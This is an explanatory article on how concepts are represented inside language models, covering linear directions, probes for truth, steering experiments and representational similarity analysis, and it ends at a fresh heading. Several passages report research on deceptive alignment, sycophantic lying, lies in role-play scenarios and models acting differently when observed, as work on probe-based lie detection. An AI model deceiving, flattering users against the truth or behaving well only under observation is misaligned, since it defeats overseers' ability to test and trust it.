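# Concept representations in AI models and whether they predict behaviour

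## Concepts inside neural networks and what it means to act on them

A concept representation is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that carries information about a concept across many inputs. Large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, contain many such patterns. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists published cases including the plural, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, and liberal or conservative perspective. Models learn these patterns during training, without engineers writing them in. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

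Researchers can now find such patterns fairly easily, but they have much more difficulty showing that a pattern is related to what the model then writes or does.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. This lookup is called embedding. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

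Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that in "the dog that bit the postman ran" the vector at "ran" can include information about the dog. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

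Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it works on. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector after layer L is a running total:

x_L = x_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing itself but carries information between layers. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token, and in studies of language models it usually comes from the residual stream.

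Researchers look for a concept such as "dog" as a direction in the stream, which mixes all the numbers in fixed proportions, rather than as a single "dog number". They do this because the individual numbers have no special standing. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would produce exactly the same text.

### Concepts as directions

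The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness: the further an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly that layer represents the input as furry. Different cats end up close together because they all score high on furriness, pointed ears and much else. In the form given by *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), an activation h is a weighted sum,

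h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where b is a constant, each v is a direction of length one, and each α is the strength with which that direction is present. To estimate how much of a concept an activation contains, one projects h onto the concept's direction: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products.

The directions need only be nearly perpendicular, and a space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were rare, the networks stored more than two, an arrangement called superposition, but the features interfered with each other somewhat.

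The same paper popularised the hypothesis, but the idea is older. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. How well this worked for other analogies depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recall that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

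The idea that networks represent features as directions remains a hypothesis, and the evidence counts against its strong version, which says they represent every feature this way. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that many features are roughly linear over a useful range. Curved and straight structure can also coexist. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) builds on work finding that models lay out numbers along curves but compare them using straight directions.

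No counterexample can refute the weak version, that *some* features are directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, concept and data for every such claim. A network trained on move records from the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Researchers used a linear method to read the colour of each piece from the network's activations, and were right 62–75% of the time when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% of the time when they classified them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

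The word "direction" can also mean two things: a vector added to an activation to change it, or a vector onto which an activation is projected to take a reading. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that these are different mathematical objects. If all activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, a vector v used for pushing becomes Av, whereas a vector w used for reading becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed). Both are stored as lists of the same length, so it is easy to use one in place of the other without noticing.

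### Where the methods come from

Most of the tools for studying concept representations are older than language models. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how psychologists, who cannot observe concepts directly, infer them from behaviour. In one standard procedure, people judge how similar pairs of things are, such as a robin and a sparrow or a robin and a bat. A technique called multidimensional scaling then turns the judgements into a map on which similar things lie close together. The map is a guess about how people represent these things in their minds, based entirely on the answers they gave.

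To illustrate how neuroscientists decode brain recordings, *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses a kind of experiment in which volunteers look at striped patterns with one of two tilts while a scanner measures blood oxygen in many small blocks of brain tissue. The measurements from N blocks during one viewing give a point in an N-dimensional space. Researchers train a classifier to find a boundary between the points for the two tilts, then test it on new measurements. If it does better than chance, they have decoded the tilt from brain activity.

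Many of them went on to conclude that the brain activity represented whatever they could decode from it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because a classifier will use any difference it finds, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best evidence is that decoders recover the direction of motion more reliably from V1, an early visual area, than from another area, V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding would therefore put V1 first, even though most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all.

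Both traditions carry over to neural networks, where experimenters have far more freedom. They can record every activation exactly, then run the same input again with one vector in a middle layer changed and see how the output differs. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence tissue, but they cannot rewrite a chosen pattern of activity in a volunteer's brain and replay the same moment. The extra freedom depends on access to the model's internals, so outsiders who see only a closed model's answers have to infer its concepts from its behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

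### Four claims that often run together

When a study reports that a model "has" the concept of fairness, the evidence may support any of four claims. The concept may be *decodable*, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) can use them to classify situations as fair or unfair. The model may *organise the concept as people do*, so that cases people find alike have similar activations. The representation may *predict behaviour*, meaning that when it differs, the model's answers or actions tend to differ too. Or it may *cause behaviour*, so that altering it changes the output in the way one would expect from the concept.

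People often confuse these claims. Lee and colleagues find that writers on linear representations often fail to distinguish how a representation forms from how it is used.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition alone is easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents the streets to a driver because she uses it to navigate them, while nothing she does depends on the information about the ink.

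Yetman's conditions rightly do not require a model's concepts to resemble people's. A model could use a concept of fairness in everything it does and still arrange cases in a way no person would recognise. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite findings that image models that are better at recognising objects often match human similarity judgements less closely, and that a closer match does not always make a model's behaviour more human-like.

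### A network with two numbers

A concept can be decoded from a network's hidden state even if it has no effect on the output. Suppose a network reads short stories and labels each one cheerful or gloomy, and its hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for a cheerful story and −1 for a gloomy one. The second is +1 if the story has a dog and −1 if not. The network outputs "cheerful" when the first number is positive and "gloomy" when it is negative, regardless of the second number.

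Now train a probe to detect dogs. It learns to give the first number a weight of zero and the second a weight of one, and it is right every time. Here is what happens to a cheerful dog story when an experimenter flips one number or the other:

| Intervention | Hidden state | Probe | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1) | dog | cheerful |
| Flip the second number | (+1, −1) | no dog | cheerful |
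| Flip the first number | (−1, +1) | dog | gloomy |

Decoding is perfect, and changing the number that carries the concept changes nothing in the output.

The example also shows that a number can predict the network's label without affecting it. Suppose 90% of the dog stories in a collection are cheerful and 90% of the other stories are gloomy. The second number then predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Flipping it still doesn't change the label, because the correlation comes only from the mix of stories in the collection.

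In real models, every layer writes to the same wide stream, but a single attention head often works with only 64 dimensions of it, so any given component leaves much of the information in the stream unused. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found something close to the toy case in the model Qwen3 14B. The model's activations often revealed which broader category a word belonged to, but the directions that carried this information had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

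However, an intervention can fail even when the network uses the representation. The toy network could have a third number that copies the first, and answer "cheerful" if either is positive. Flipping only the first number in a cheerful story would then leave the answer unchanged, although either number is enough to produce it. Yetman raises this problem, known as overdetermination, for experiments on real models.

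### What counts as behaviour

Studies that link representations to behaviour measure behaviour in quite different ways. The most fine-grained measure is the probability a model gives to an answer. An intervention can have a measurable effect on this probability without changing which answer is more likely, for example by lowering "yes" from 0.60 to 0.55 on a yes-or-no question. Other studies measure stated preferences by having the model choose between options or rate them, as a person would in a survey. Some use free text, which is closer to what users see, but a person or another model has to score it, so the result depends partly on the scoring rule. Others measure actions over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code, where each action changes the situation for the next.

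Results on one of these measures may not hold on another. In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, Lin (2025) warns psychologists that a model's output may change with the answer format (open or closed), the order of items, and even punctuation and capitalization. Lin also recommends comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with the instruct version, further trained to follow instructions, because the two may respond quite differently.

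The effect of altering a representation also depends on the length of the task. Suppose the change adds a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, too little to notice in single answers. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real steps are not independent, and a model may correct an early mistake or build on it, so only a test of the whole task can show how large the effect is.

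### Situations nobody has tested

Developers cannot judge a model by its behaviour alone, because they cannot test it in every situation it will meet, and models that work in very different ways can all behave well on tests. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school from a starting point she has never used before. She may have used a map, or she may have taken every second right turn, a rule that happens to work in her town. Her arrival doesn't show which method she used, but if one of those turns were closed, a map would help her find another route and the rule would not. BERT, an older language model, used a similar shortcut when researchers tested whether it could tell if one sentence followed from another. It relied partly on whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, which worked on common test sets but failed on a set designed to make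 the rule misleading.

Barez and colleagues argue that the standard behavioural safeguards in AI safety, such as training on human ratings and having testers try to provoke bad answers, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Examining the model's representations might reveal what the tests miss, but the survey leaves open whether current methods are good enough.

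Forecasts of a network's behaviour will be unreliable if they are based on the wrong representation. If someone used the dog number to forecast the two-number network's labels, the forecasts would be right 90% of the time on the collection described above, but every forecast would be wrong on a book of sad dog stories.

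## Decoding a concept with a probe, and the case of truth

In the two-number network, it was obvious which number carried the information about dogs. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so researchers usually train a probe to find out what information it carries. A lot of this work is about truth, partly because a probe that could detect false statements from a model's activations as the model wrote them would work as a lie detector.

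### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a standard procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They take 1,594 short statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false, and run each one through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers. At one layer they record the activation for the last token, the full stop. This is the only token that can reflect the whole statement, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which they label 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

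The probe turns each list into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the same sum of products as in a projection. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5, and −2 becomes 0.12. Logistic regression trains the probe by adjusting w and b to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first and omit b. The trained w is a concept direction, so the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

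Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 of the statements and test on the other 478. The test is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,116 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. They measure success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

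### The difference between two averages

Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why this direction can better reflect how a model stores a concept than one found by logistic regression.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Making a statement true instead of false shifts the activation by (4, 0), and making it about a city instead of an animal shifts it by (2, 2). The four kinds of statement might then have these activations:

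| | About a city | About an animal |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0). The difference, (4, 0), is exactly the shift that truth produces. Logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, which is (1, −1). A statement's score along that direction is its first number minus its second, so both kinds of true statement score 2 and both kinds of false statement score −2. Topic doesn't affect this score, so (1, −1) is the better direction for reading truth.

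The logistic regression direction is worse than the difference in averages for changing truth. Adding the difference in averages, (4, 0), to the false city statement, (−1, 1), gives (3, 1), the true city statement. Adding (2, −2), a step along the logistic regression direction, gives (1, −1), a true statement about an animal instead of a city. This illustrates the distinction that Yao, Li and Liu draw between a vector for reading and a vector for pushing. The two directions are closely related. Marks and Tegmark prove that correcting the difference in averages for how the numbers vary together within each group, a method called linear discriminant analysis, gives the direction that logistic regression would find with unlimited data, provided both groups vary in the same way.

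### How a probe can mislead

A probe can score well by memorising words. Activations carry a lot of information about which word the model is reading, so a probe for parts of speech may learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, one word at a time. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with a control task, a method devised by Hewitt and Liang. Every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might count as a verb throughout. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can only memorise them. The probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task is its selectivity. A probe that scores 92% on parts of speech and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 7 points. One that scores 88% and 40% has a selectivity of 48 points, and is much better evidence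 that the model encodes parts of speech.

Labels can also correlate with something other than the concept. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, a probe for correctness can score well by detecting length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) block this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word is right. Each word follows correct and wrong answers equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

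One study trained probes for three small models on one set of trivia questions, then tested them on new questions from that set and from two others. On the original set, ordinary correct-or-wrong probes did better than balanced probes for two of the three models (for Llama-3.2-3B, an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69). On the other two sets, the balanced probes did better in five of six comparisons, though their AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.74. The reversal is consistent with the ordinary probes having picked up quirks of the first set, but the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which could explain some of it.

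A third danger is that the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Suppose the activations encode the names "Paris" and "France" but not whether they belong together. With enough examples, a powerful probe could learn the geography and classify the statements correctly, but its success would not be evidence that the model had worked out the answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) notes that this ambiguity caused a crisis of confidence in early probing research. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

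The same doubt applies to Bhandari and colleagues' conclusion that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. They inferred this from finding that small neural networks usually made better probes than linear classifiers. But their label depends on whether the answer's correctness matches the added word. If the model stores correctness and the added word along separate directions, a small network can compute whether they match, but a linear probe cannot. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from its ability to make this comparison.

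Training probes on a network with random weights helps to test whether a probe could learn to tell true statements from false ones without relying on what the model has learned. Such a network still passes on information about its input words, in scrambled form, so a probe that could learn the task alone should still succeed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on the resulting activations. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 with the real weights. However, the statements were about animals and came from a collection of only 164, too few for a probe to learn many facts about animals. A larger set would make the check more demanding.

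Passing these checks makes it more likely that the probe reads the concept, especially if the probe also works on topics and phrasings absent from its training data. The checks cannot show that the model uses what the probe reads, because showing that requires an intervention.

### Finding concepts without labels

A probe can only look for a concept that someone has labelled, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. Kendiukhov describes sparse autoencoders as auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly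 and try to name what they have in common.

Autoencoders can find concepts nobody was looking for, but the names given to them are guesses that need testing. Training also doesn't push an autoencoder to give any particular concept its own direction, so it may split "truth" into several narrower features, or leave it out if it contributes little to the reconstruction. A probe fits a direction directly to the concept, so it is the more natural choice when labels exist, as they do for simple true and false statements.

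### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations of a language model as it processed true and false statements on various topics, and the network classified the statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the same classifier on statements containing the word "not", and it failed. They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlated with truth only in the training statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, point out that those training statements were all affirmative.

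Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be how closely the words in a statement are associated. Affirmative statements about cities are true when the city and country are closely associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. But "The city of Paris is not in France" is false despite the same association. The probability that a model gives to a text is also an unreliable measure of truth. For LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities, and at −0.63 for negated ones.

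To separate truth from features that correlate with it, Marks and Tegmark built sets of very simple statements about the locations of cities, translations from Spanish, and which of two numbers is larger. They also included opposites such as "smaller than" and versions with "not". When they projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements separated visibly within each set. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements in the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along a shared one.

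In the two larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, probes also transferred surprisingly far. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These control probes did well on datasets where likelihood and truth coincide, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where they diverge, so the truth probes must have picked up more than plausibility.

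They then changed the activations. The model saw a Spanish translation followed by "This statement is:", and they measured the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Next they added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured the gap again. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled genuinely true ones, or the reverse. If the gap is normally −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, for example, moving the false ones to +0.4 scores 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

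| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

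The two methods gave probes of very similar accuracy on the translations, but the difference in averages had a far greater effect on the model's answers, as the two-number example would suggest. The gap in effect was much smaller in the 70B model. A direction learned from cities also changed answers about Spanish words, so it can't have been specific to geography.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret, because a direction for likely text worked nearly as well as some truth directions. Among Spanish translations, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so pushing towards either may have much the same effect. The intervention shows that these directions influence the model's verdict, but the classification tests are better evidence that the directions represent truth.

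### Two directions, or one that takes time to form

Bürger and colleagues explain the trouble with negation by proposing that activations contain two directions related to truth. They model the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements, and from true to false in negated ones.

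The formula predicts when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained on them by subtracting averages points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). How well the probe separates those depends on the product of the two:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is stronger, the probe systematically labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

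Poulis and colleagues found both cases, and a third, in one model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their main analysis, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers t_G was dominant, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were first opposed, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. The two-direction picture is accurate for the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, but the model seems to have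 only partly processed negation by that point.

Training on affirmative and negated statements together avoids much of the problem, even at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a separate direction for whether a statement is negated. It classified 94% of statements on unfamiliar topics correctly, no better than logistic regression trained on the same mixture. They also tested it on lies, by giving LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent under pressure to sell a house with hidden termites answers a buyer who asks about insects. The classifier correctly identified 95% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, against 79% for logistic regression. The test was small, with 49 lies and 55 truthful replies that one of the researchers had sorted by hand, and the lies were plain misstatements of fact.

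Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions still evenly matched in the instruct version, so the probes might well have done better at a later layer. Still, stronger models probably represent truth more consistently, as Marks and Tegmark had also found.

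### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder but kept them about cities and countries, so that the model needed no new knowledge. Probes trained on simple statements still worked when a statement joined two facts with "and", but did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained directly on statements of this kind had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations carried information about whether the count was right. A probe trained on an easier version, with only two cities to check, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same statements. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the decline.

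The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities made the truth direction in early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Asking a model to judge a statement seems to bring its representations of different kinds of truth closer together.

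In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of truth: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and in ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lying. To collect examples of such lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again after a user claiming expertise had stated a preferred answer, and looked for cases where the model switched from its original answer to the user's. On these cases, probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than guessing.

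Ying and colleagues show that the model does have a general representation of truth. When they trained a single probe on all the datasets together, including the sycophantic answers, it did well on every one of them. Training on one kind of truth does not find this general direction, because the probe mixes general directions with ones specific to its own examples. Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from universal to very narrow. A lie detector built this way may still fail on new kinds of lies, since the general probe's training data already included the sycophantic lies it detected.

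They also report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts how well one will work on the other's data, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, has an R² of only 0.56. The better measure weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies nearly all of it correctly, so the more the other probe agrees with it, the more accurate that other probe will almost always be. The high R² is therefore less of a discovery than it seems, though the measure is still useful for comparing directions.

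The training that turns a base model into a chat model may have made its representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on the factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70B model, and 0.62 in the chat version.

A truth direction can stop working within one conversation, and testing a probe only on isolated sentences would not reveal this. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affect information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of unrelated general knowledge stays much the same.

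### From a truth direction to a belief

If a model has a state that tracks truth, it is tempting to say that the model believes some things and not others. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for this in 2024, which Friedman and Duede (2026) set out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*:

- **Accuracy:** the state marks true things as true, at least where one would expect the system to know.
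- **Coherence:** the states fit together, so that a model which marks "Paris is in France" as true marks its negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state does this across different subjects.
- **Use:** the state helps to produce what the system does.

There is strong evidence that probes are accurate on simple facts. They are coherent under negation in the later layers of the better models, but not in the early ones. It is harder to find a truth direction that works uniformly across subjects and that the model also uses. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered factual questions, and measured how strongly it favoured the correct answer over a wrong one. Most of the narrow directions helped slightly, but the general direction, which worked across subjects, made the model slightly worse, so the model did not seem to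 use it to answer correctly in that experiment. Marks and Tegmark's directions carried over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words, but only among very simple statements.

Friedman and Duede argue that even a state meeting all four conditions might be an *acceptance* rather than a belief. They take the term from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who uses it for treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer may be confident that a rope will hold 200 kilograms, yet assume it holds only 100 when a person will hang from it. For a sack of sand, she would use the higher figure. Her acceptance changes with the stakes, but she would change her belief about the rope only if she had new evidence.

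Acceptances can be accurate, fit together, occur across many topics and guide behaviour, so the four conditions don't exclude them. A probe doesn't exclude them either, because its training labels record only whether each statement is true. Distinguishing acceptance from belief requires seeing how the system treats the same proposition as the stakes and the evidence change. Friedman and Duede also worry that labels for "true" would fit "widely believed by experts" almost equally well. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this problem with the statements they used.

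They conclude that researchers should study behaviour first, across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text. They base this on an argument from neuroscience. When some electric fish meet, they change their electric fields to avoid jamming each other's. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these broad signals were related to communication, and that prey produced narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

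Goldstein and Levinstein are more favourable to examining a model's internals. Discussing whether language models have desires, they grant that there is much less behavioural evidence for models than for people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Friedman and Duede quote and dispute this discussion. Such access is a great advantage if a belief or desire is an internal state with a certain role. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the matter unsettled and the evidence on the use condition unclear.

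The history of truth probes shows that researchers can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent. But behaviour is ambiguous too. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models often misdescribe what they are doing and may act differently when they detect that someone is observing them. A model that gives a user's preferred answer may have changed its estimate of what is true or may only be going along with the user, and its output is the same either way.

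Their objection is strongest against the data used so far. An experimenter could keep the evidence for a statement fixed, raise the stakes of being wrong, and record whether the truth reading changes along with the answer. The reading would suggest belief if it changed only with the evidence, and acceptance if it changed with the stakes. But the experimenter would have to retrain the probe in each setting, because even a question as mild as "Is the following correct?" is enough to rotate the direction it reads.

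## Comparing the arrangement of concepts: representational similarity analysis

A truth probe reads one concept from one model, and its weights don't work in any other. To find out whether two models arrange their concepts alike, or whether a model arranges them as people do, many researchers instead use representational similarity analysis (RSA) or related methods, which compare how far apart the same concepts are in each system.

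### From activations to distances

Suppose one model represents "dog" with 4,096 numbers and another with 5,120. The first number in one need not correspond to the first number in the other. This is true even if the models have the same design and training data but started from different random weights, because the order and orientation of the numbers in a layer are arbitrary. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with outputs. We can compare the answers of two image classifiers directly because both have an output for "cat" and an output for "dog", but their middle layers have no shared labels.

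Neuroscientists had faced a harder version of this problem when testing computational models against brain recordings, because it was difficult to match a model's units to recorded cells or blocks of tissue. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, suggested comparing tables of the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Each table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, has one row and one column for each item. A hundred words give a 100 by 100 table, however many numbers each activation contains.

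*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Researchers can also fill one in from people's behaviour, using similarity judgements or, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge suggests, how often people confuse two things or how long they take to choose.

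### Dog, wolf, chair and table

An RSA has three steps. Record one activation per item in each system, compute the distance between every pair of items, and correlate the two lists of distances. With N items there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four items give six. Here are made-up activations for two systems, one with two numbers per item and one with three:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
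| Wolf | (0, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Chair | (4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Table | (4, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two activations is the square root of the summed squared differences. In system A, dog and table are √(3² + 2²) = 3.61 apart. The six distances, ranked from shortest to longest, are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B | Squared difference in rank |
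|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 1.00 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog–chair | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog–table | 3.61 | 4 | 3.16 | 4 | 0 |
| Wolf–chair | 4.00 | 5 | 4.24 | 6 | 1 |
| Wolf–table | 4.47 | 6 | 4.12 | 5 | 1 |
| Chair–table | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, compares only the ranks. For m pairs without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89

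A score of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Much of this 0.89 comes from one coarse division that both systems make, between animals and furniture. Two systems that agreed on that division and ordered everything else at random would score 0.69 on average.

### Whether a match could be luck

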